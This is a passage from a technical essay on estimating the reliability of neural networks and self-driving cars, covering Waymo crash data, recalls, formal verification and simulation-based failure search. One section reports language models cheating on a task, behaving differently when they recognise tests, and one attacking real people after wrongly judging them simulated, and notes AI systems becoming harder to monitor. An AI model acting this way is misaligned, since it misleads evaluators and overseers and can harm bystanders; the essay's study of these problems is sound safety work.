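The effect is smaller in Littlewood and colleagues' own example, where the old system fails on average about once in 1,000 demands. After 100,000 failure-free demands, reusing the old beliefs gives an expected failure probability of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the new system. The cautious calculation gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as high.

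The old record helps much less if the assessor is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse. In the same example, 100,000 failure-free demands then support an expected failure probability of 1.14 × 10⁻⁴. A standard test that ignores the old system would need only about 40,000 demands to show, at 99% confidence, that the failure probability is no higher than that. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because one is an average and the other an upper limit, but they suggest that an old record helps only when there are strong grounds for believing the update did no harm.

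Those grounds are hard to find for a retrained network. For bug fixes in ordinary software, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value of c, since programmers' fixes help more often than they do harm. A developer of learned policies could count how often past retraining made the policy worse, but when failures are rare, getting that count would take as much testing as the developer hoped to save. Companies that pool mileage from many software releases face this problem at every release.

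The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to an environment that engineers believe is no harsher. Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5 as a case where that belief was wrong. For a retrained driving policy, engineers may need to believe both that the new policy is no worse than the old one and that its environment is no harsher, because retraining changes the policy and some of the situations it meets.

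### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues tried to adapt reliability assessment to networks that classify inputs. Their method relies on an observation about common image collections: images with different correct labels are always at least a certain distance apart in their pixel values. If a small region, or *cell*, is narrower than this distance, every input in it should have the same correct label. One labelled example can then serve as the test oracle for the whole cell. The method has four steps:

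1. Divide the input space into cells. For the points in the square, the closest two examples with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers used cells 0.004 wide, which gave 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the probability that the next input will fall in each cell. The researchers placed a smooth bump over every recorded input and added up the bumps.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and find the share that the network misclassifies. If a cell contains examples with conflicting labels, assume that the network is always wrong there. If it contains no examples, use the label that the network itself gives most often.
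4. Multiply each cell's error rate by the cell's probability and add up the results.

The researchers tried this on three sets of artificial points:

| Dataset | Error on separate test points | Average error, all cells equally likely | Error weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

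The results for sparse data are worrying because the method's upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.832%, but the network got 8% of the test points wrong. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, both figures estimate the same quantity and should not differ by a factor of ten unless there were very few test points. The method's treatment of empty cells may explain the low cell errors better than Dong and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the network is robust to small changes in its inputs. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method takes the network's wrong answer as the correct label and records no errors there. The confidence limit does not allow for this bias.

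The full method does not work for high-dimensional inputs, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In another experiment, each image from an underwater robot's camera consisted of 196,608 numbers. Splitting each number's range in two would create so many cells that their count would have more than 59,000 digits. Almost none would contain a recorded image, and most would contain nothing a camera could produce.

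For images, the researchers therefore used a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, and estimated the operational profile from those numbers. They then tested slightly altered copies of a random sample of images. This can show that small changes to familiar images cause a network to make errors. On two standard image collections, networks with ordinary training made more errors, on average, on the altered copies than on the original test images. But the sample can't show how a network responds to an object that appears in none of the recorded data.

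The method exposed a trade-off in *adversarial training*, which adds altered images designed to cause errors to the training set. This training lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater robot in simulation. On a real wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, the same kind of training cut the average precision of detection from 0.98 to about 0.81 and may have made the network less reliable overall. Dong and colleagues still regard the operational profile, the correct labels and the distribution of inputs within each cell as open problems. They assessed only classification, not detection timing or object tracking.

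### Systems that recognise a test

Test results can also fail to predict how an advanced language model behaves in use if the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them. Suppose a system fails with probability p₁ when it recognises a test and p₂ when it does not. If it recognises every test, more hours of testing give a more precise estimate of p₁ but no information about p₂.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester who always included the line would get a figure near 7% for Fable 5.2, however many runs they did. The experiment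 was small, and peralice calls the findings tentative. The task was also artificial, so the 34% doesn't measure how often the model cheats in real use.

Anthropic checks whether its models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company analysed Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better or the worse.

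Models can also mistake real use for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident during a cybersecurity evaluation in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

If tests before release are less informative, developers have to rely more on monitoring systems in use, which is also becoming harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

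These findings concern advanced language models that work as agents, not small control networks. The 41-weight lane-keeping network receives only the car's position, angle and speed, so it will steer the same way on a test track and a public road whenever those three numbers are the same.

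## What can the record of self-driving cars establish?

Driverless taxis are the largest field trial so far of learned components in a safety-critical role. In Waymo's taxis, which operate in US cities, trained networks identify vehicles and people in the sensor data and predict where they will move. Networks also increasingly help to choose the car's path. Much of the rest is conventional, including the maps, the backup hardware and the software that turns a chosen path into steering and braking. Staff can also advise a car remotely. A low crash rate therefore reflects the whole service and does not show how often any one network errs.

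### The 275-million-mile test

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to match human drivers' safety. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the rule for failure-free testing gives

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

In *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Smith (2018) quotes an estimate that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required fatality-free miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same calculation requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles at the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

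Waymo's fleet now covers roughly that distance every week. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 on its *Safety Impact* page. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives 170.7 million through 2025, so the cars drove more than a third of the total in six months. The distance looked impractical in 2016 but is no longer an obstacle. However, the cars have had injury crashes, so analysts have to compare crash rates instead of counting failure-free miles.

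### Far fewer injury crashes

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It takes the human figures from police crash records and state mileage data, and weights them toward the areas where its own cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence limits |
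|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The limits come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They allow only for chance variation in Waymo's count and assume the human rate is exact. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and sometimes cannot get the report in time. Even if ten more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 78%.

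The improvement varies with the type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The method of comparing self-driving cars' crash rates with human benchmarks comes from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites one study of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

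In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes were serious enough for a police report, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. With 64 crashes, the range of uncertainty from chance alone is a reduction of about 59% to 75%. The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies' mileage was not available.

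### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo weights its comparison by area because a company that drove only on quiet streets would look safe beside a city-wide average. Location matters a great deal, since human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one. But Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is about 65% below even the Phoenix figure, so easy routes are unlikely to explain the whole difference between Waymo and human drivers. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and it provides no evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in all the cities it covers.

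Another objection is that average human drivers are a weak standard, because they include drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on existing traffic, which includes those drivers. The age of the cars appears to matter little in insurance data. Across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

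Comparing self-driving cars with sober, attentive drivers would be a more demanding test, but researchers would need to know how many miles such people drive. Waymo also knows of no public data that would allow a full comparison with taxi and ride-hailing drivers. The paper on insurance pricing does cite a narrower comparison, a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover of driverless cars and Uber drivers in San Francisco.

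The human figures also depend on how many crashes people report. Waymo raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but the similar reduction in airbag deployments suggests that empty trips are not the main reason for the result.

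Waymo's cars can ask a person for information in unusual situations, so critics question whether they are truly autonomous. Waymo answers that remote help has always been part of the design and that an outside audit found its programme consistent with industry practice. This is a good answer for claims about the taxi service, but it does not support claims about the networks alone. If Waymo cut the number of remote staff, the miles already driven would become weaker evidence of the service's safety.

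### Why the record is still inconclusive about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Some or all of its three crashes in the most serious category may have been fatal. The table gives the highest fatal-crash rate compatible with the mileage, at 95% confidence, for each possible number of fatal crashes.

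| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US traffic death rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. Against a typical rate of 1.2, Waymo could barely demonstrate that it matches human drivers even with no fatal crashes, and a single fatal crash would make the result inconclusive.

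That one crash might have little to do with how the Waymo drove. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August, after the period the table covers, in which another car struck the man first. Over thousands of deaths, such cases would affect the rates for human drivers and Waymo alike, but when only about three deaths are expected, each one can change the conclusion.

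The national death rate is also only a rough benchmark. It covers rural roads and freeways, and it counts deaths, whereas the table counts crashes involving a Waymo. Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is.

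The time needed to show that Waymo's rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles depends on how far below it is. If the true rate is 80% lower, 525 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing a reduction. The fleet could reach that total in little more than a year at its 2026 pace. If the true rate is only 20% lower, an 80% chance of showing a reduction would require about 12 billion miles, or 60 years at the same pace.

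### Converting road deaths to aviation's units

Aviation targets use hours, so comparing them with road deaths requires an average speed. At 30 miles an hour, the human death rate is

1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

This is 360 times the aircraft limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure condition, so matching human drivers is far easier to test.

The aviation limit applies to a single failure condition, whereas the Concorde calculation allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all of an aircraft's systems together. The human road rate is only 3.6 times the Concorde figure. The two figures still measure different risks. The road figure includes deaths from drunk driving, speeding and bad weather, while the aviation figure covers only the aircraft's systems. One airliner crash can also kill hundreds of people.

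At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's mileage amounts to about nine million hours of driving. To show a death rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet would need to drive three billion hours, or 90 billion miles, without a death, which would take about 450 years at the 2026 pace. American drivers cover that distance in about 11 days, so only a fleet on the scale of national traffic could produce such evidence quickly.

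### How much road testing prior evidence can save

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores anything engineers knew about a car before it went on the road. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used conservative Bayesian inference to include that knowledge without introducing hidden optimistic assumptions.

Suppose assessors want to be 95% confident that a car's rate of fatal failures is no higher than the human death rate, p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. From simulations and design reviews, they have a degree of confidence θ that the car meets a stricter goal, ε, which is ten times lower than p. They are not willing to assume anything else. The worst case consistent with this belief is that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal is just worse than a human driver. After n miles without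 a death, their confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this to 0.95 gives the mileage they need:

| Initial confidence that the car is ten times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Kalra and Paddock's method would require 250 million miles at this death rate. Strong prior evidence therefore cuts the required driving by almost three-quarters, but an assessor who starts with 50% confidence gets no reduction. Only the Bayesian method gives a probability that the car is safe enough, so the two methods make slightly different claims.

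One death can eliminate the reduction in required mileage. In the worst case, the assessor's 90% confidence rested entirely on the possibility that the car never fails fatally, which a fatal failure rules out. To keep any of that confidence, the assessor must also accept a lower limit on the failure rate. If the assessor is certain that no car is more than a hundred times safer than a human driver, one fatal failure raises the required mileage from 69 million to about 450 million, more than the 395 million the conventional method would need with one death.

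Zhao and colleagues later found that even limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims. For a car that relies on learned components, the hard part is justifying the 90% figure. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the initiating driver, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is relevant, but the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal mistakes that human drivers rarely make.

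### Defects that appeared on the road

Waymo has issued recalls for several such mistakes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo had already identified the problem when the regulator began to investigate in May 2024, but it did not finish installing the main correction across the fleet until late December.

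A software update introduced a defect in how Waymo's cars responded to stopped school buses. US drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had caused no known trouble with stopped school buses before the update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking it.

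Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and began installing a correction on 5 November. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the federal investigation began in October after an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. The old feature had not changed, but a new prediction method gave it different outputs to work from. Tests of either part alone could easily have missed the problem. It is unclear from the filing whether the new method was a retrained network, although retraining could have the same effect.

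Corrections can also fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions on which Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. After the first six, in April 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced new precautions. Seven more cars entered construction zones on 18 May, driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries.

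California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles and stopped all freeway driving.

The 13 entries in the June recall happened on only three days. The cars all run much the same software, so one unusual arrangement of cones can mislead several of them within hours. The confidence limits for Waymo's crash rates assume that crashes happen independently, but a defect of this kind could cause many at once.

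These defects also had almost no effect on the published injury rates. The school-bus violations caused no collisions, the collisions with gates injured nobody, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. A fleet can therefore have a low injury rate and a dangerous defect.

### Which software did the miles test?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases. Waymo defends this by pointing out that splitting the data would make each comparison less certain, and that studies of automatic braking often combine systems from several manufacturers. Recent releases also account for much of the mileage because the fleet has grown quickly. These are good reasons to combine releases when measuring what the service has done so far. To decide whether a new release is safe enough, Waymo relies on separate tests and acceptance criteria.

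Zhao and colleagues applied reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's earlier road tests, in which human drivers could take over, to look for a trend across updates. Takeovers are frequent enough to show whether the system is improving, but the situations that prompt them may differ from those that cause deaths.

The release with the school-bus defect was current for 11 weeks. At the pace of early 2026, the fleet would drive about 43 million miles in that time. Human drivers would have about nine crashes with serious injuries or deaths over that distance, so a release with no such crashes would show a clear improvement. But human drivers would cause only about 0.5 deaths on average, so a release with no deaths could still have a death rate nearly six times the human rate, at 95% confidence.

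## Can proofs or searches for rare failures replace test hours?

Even Waymo's fleet can't drive far enough on one software release to measure that release's death rate. Engineers can try to avoid the long wait for failures by proving mathematically that a network never gives a certain wrong output, or by searching for the rare situations in which it fails.

### How a solver checks every input

*Formal verification* of a network means proving that its output meets a condition for every input in a stated range. The three-unit steering network described earlier is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the condition is that the network never steers right when the car is between 0 and 3 metres to the right of the lane's centre. Testers could try thousands of positions in that range and still miss a failure at a position between two of them.

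For any fixed combination of active and inactive units, the steering angle is a linear function of the position x, which a solver can check easily. Three units have eight combinations of states, but the range of x rules out most of them. For positive x, unit 1 is always active and unit 2 always inactive, so the solver only has to split on unit 3:

- If x is at most 1.5, the angle is −2x, which is never to the right.
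- If x is more than 1.5, the angle is −2x + 10(x − 1.5) = 8x − 15, which is to the right whenever x exceeds 1.875.

The solver therefore reports a counterexample, such as x = 2. If the engineers had asked only about positions up to 1.8 metres, both cases would have passed. The result would then hold for every position in that range, so they would not need to estimate a failure probability for it.

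Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units can produce as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A practical solver therefore has to avoid most of the splits.

### The ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks of this size that were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft computers, so they replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

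Each network has 300 units and receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that would violate the property being checked. While it adjusts other values, it temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its sum. Only after correcting a unit five times does it split the problem into two cases, one where the unit's output is zero and one where it equals the sum. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the tighter limits on the remaining values often determined which case applied to each of the others.

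| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" in one set of encounters with an aircraft directly ahead | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
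| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| After "weak left" with a large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The last counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to correct it by retraining the network, but proofs about the old network would not apply to the retrained one.

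Developers had previously tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, those tests would have shown only that the failure rate was below about two per million encounters, at 95% confidence. The proofs cover every combination of the five numbers within the stated ranges.

### What solvers can handle now

Solvers have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on the same problems. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with at most 116 seconds allowed for each, by proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the property in the first row of the table. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition.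 Like other leading tools, it first calculates quick, loose bounds on the network's output and splits the problem only if they are too loose to settle it.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only 125 of 200 on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. Each of the 18 problems concerned small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, so these results don't show that a property can be proved for every photograph a camera might take.

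Proofs about images also cover only some of the images. One classifier in the 2026 competition, specially trained to be easier to verify, labelled 83.5% of a set of small test photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct if no pixel value changes by more than 2 steps out of 255. For another 6.6%, it had no answer after 1,000 seconds. A guarantee that leaves out a third of ordinary test images can't support a claim of one failure in a billion.

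### Checking the controller and the vehicle together

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories. Katz and colleagues did not determine whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice will stay clear of others. *Closed-loop* analysis addresses such questions by combining the network with equations for the vehicle's motion. The solver starts with a set of possible positions, works out every command the network could give, and calculates all the positions the vehicle could reach next. It repeats these steps until it reaches a time limit or finds a set of positions that the vehicle can never leave.

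For the three-unit network, suppose that each degree of steering moves the car ten centimetres sideways before the next decision. Within 1.5 metres of the centre, the next position is then

x − 0.1 × 2x = 0.8x.

A car that starts anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5 metres will be between −1.2 and 1.2 metres one step later, so it never leaves the original range. The proof still works if wind can push the car up to 0.3 metres sideways at each step, because 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. But a steady push of 0.31 metres to the right eventually takes the car past 1.5 metres, where unit 3 becomes active and the network steers it off the road. The guarantee therefore depends on how far the wind can push the car at each step, which has to be measured.

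The competitions include larger problems of this kind. In one set, a network controls a simulated quadrotor drone, and the task is to determine whether the drone moves closer to a stable state from every starting point in a given region. In 2026 α,β-CROWN and another tool, Vibecheck, settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, Kaulen and colleagues explain that the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second network trained to approximate them. The proofs apply to this approximation, so engineers still have to show how closely it matches a real drone.

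Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for closed-loop problems, which complements VNN-COMP's focus on the network alone. A faster approach is to train a network to predict the answer, like the classifiers of unsafe states described earlier, but it is weaker because it provides a statistical estimate of the error rate instead of a proof. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017) reports that each prediction took about a millisecond, but on one of three systems the best network wrongly labeled about 0.07% of the test states as safe.

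### What a proof leaves open

A solver can correctly report that a network violates a property when the property itself is too strict. Thirty-five ACAS Xu networks violated the second property in the table, but the researchers later judged their behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. A property that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because the solver proves it and gives no warning.

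The property must also connect the network to the physical world. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide a complete argument into three proofs. The first shows that the network has a certain mathematical property. The second shows that this property keeps its intended meaning when sensors convert physical quantities into the network's inputs and other software converts its outputs into actions. The third shows that a controller with these properties keeps the whole system safe. The slides list existing proof assistants as the method for the third proof, but put question marks beside the method for the second.

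The second proof is especially hard for cameras, because no formula describes all the images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers have tried two substitutes. One is to consider small changes to a known view. A VNN-COMP problem set on indoor robots, for example, includes camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The other is to have a second network generate the images. In a set on aircraft taxiing, the generator produces the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 of those problems in 2026. Their answers cover every image the generator can produce, but those images may not include a wet runway at sunset or a bird in front of the lens.

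Computers also round numbers, while most solvers assume exact arithmetic. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this meant its answers were not guaranteed. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. If an output is very close to the limit, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network running on the aircraft's computer.

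Finally, solvers are programs and have defects of their own. The 2025 competition included 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof had to be false. The solver NeuralSAT claimed to prove 12 of the properties, and CORA claimed to prove 18. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for the winner. The winner's error rate of one in more than 3,000 is good for a research tool, but far too high to support a claim of ultra-high reliability from a single run. In the long term, the organisers want to require each tool to write out its proofs so that a much simpler program can check them.

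### Can AI make proofs cheap?

Simple checkers already exist for proofs about conventional code. Writing the proofs has been the laborious part, and at German's pace it would take more than 400 person-years for one military aircraft. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) likewise says that machine-checked mathematics has required enormous human effort.

AI agents are changing this, and now write machine-checked proofs of very large theorems. Engineers don't have to trust the agent, because the checker rejects any invalid step. Success at verifying programs depends on the language. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives success rates of 27% with the proof assistant Lean, 44% with Rust and 82% with Dafny, a language designed for automatic verification. The speaker expected these rates to rise quickly. AI has also made verification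 tools easier to build. Two researchers wrote one, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, where the organisers recorded no wrong results from it.

If proofs took less work to write, developers could use them to remove most coding errors from flight software, including rare ones that tests would miss. But a proof only shows that the code meets its requirements, so it would not have prevented the MCAS accidents or the many other failures caused by errors in the requirements.

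If an agent also writes the specification, somebody has to check that it is strong enough. For example, a program that always outputs zero satisfies the requirement to keep an aircraft's elevator command between −25 and +25 degrees. An engineer who knows the aircraft would reject that program, even though a proof checker would accept it.

AI-written proofs are also less directly useful for networks than for conventional programs. A person or an agent can prove a conventional program correct one routine at a time, because each routine has a purpose. According to the Topos Institute's slides, a network has no meaningful parts of this kind. Agents could still help with proofs about the vehicle and its surroundings.

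### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure from 1,000 trials

Engineers can still search for failures in simulation when nobody can write down the property to be proved or describe the inputs. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the tests, then adjusts the results for their higher frequency.

Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and F the set of situations in which the system fails. The failure probability p is the sum of P(x) over F. Testers can instead draw situations from a different distribution, Q, that favours dangerous ones. Since

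P(x) = Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)],

they get the right answer on average if they count each failure not as 1 but as its weight, P(x) / Q(x). This works as long as Q gives some chance to every situation in F that can occur in real use.

Suppose a car fails only when the road is icy, a pedestrian steps out late and one sensor has dropped out. Each condition holds on one trip in 100, independently of the others, so the car fails on one trip in a million. The testers simulate 1,000 trips in which each condition holds half the time. All three then coincide on one trip in eight, which gives about 125 failures. Each failure has a weight of

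(0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008,

so the estimate is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or one in a million. Its standard error is about 8%. Ordinary random testing would need about 143 million trips to be as precise.

### How a missed failure makes the estimate too low

Now suppose the car also fails whenever an overturned lorry blocks the lane, which happens on one trip in 100,000. The true failure probability is then 11 in a million. If the simulator contains no overturned lorries, running more trips narrows the error bars, but the estimate stays near one in a million, an eleventh of the true value.

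Including lorries at their natural frequency makes the method correct on average over many repetitions, but almost every single run still gives a wrong estimate. A set of 1,000 trips has a 99% chance of containing no lorry. It then gives the same low estimate, and the tester would see no sign that it is wrong. In the other 1% of cases, the estimate is on average about 90 times too high.

The speed-up therefore applies only to failures that the testers or their search program can already make more common. All other failures still require ordinary sampling, which takes three billion trials to support a limit of one in a billion.

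### Programs that search for failures

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for dangerous conditions so that testers don't have to guess them. A learning algorithm controls the random events in a simulator, such as sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a larger one if the events that led to the failure were likely. In the example above, the single lorry would earn a larger reward than the combination of ice, pedestrian and sensor fault, because the lorry is ten times as likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) used the method to find near-collisions in simulated encounters with a prototype of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

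The method finds examples of failures but doesn't estimate a failure rate, and finding none is weak evidence of safety because the search may have got stuck. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) adds a version that looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. That would help developers who need to know what retraining a network made worse.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) estimated failure rates for a simulated walking robot and a simulated car. A good policy fails too rarely for a search program to learn much from its failures. They therefore used weaker versions of the policy, which fail more often, to learn which situations were dangerous, then tested the final version mainly in those situations. This method found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days.

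Using weaker versions of a policy to guide the search for failures works when the final policy fails in the same kinds of situation as they do. A fault that appears only late in training, as a side effect of correcting something else, may occur in a situation that the weaker versions handled well. The comparison with ordinary simulation also covers only failures that ordinary simulation can find, and these are far more common than one in a billion.

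The largest speed-up, 1,000 to 100,000 times over ordinary testing, comes from Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated vehicles around a self-driving car to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and used weights to correct the resulting crash rate. To help the training, they removed the uneventful moments that make up most driving data. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

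A factor of 100,000 would cut aviation's three billion test hours to 30,000, which 100 cars could drive in less than two weeks. But the factor applies only to crashes that other drivers' manoeuvres can provoke. Waymo's cars hit chains and gates and drove into construction zones, and more aggressive simulated traffic would not have made those mistakes more common. The result also relies on a model of how often human drivers make each dangerous manoeuvre, and there is the least data on the rarest ones.

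### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

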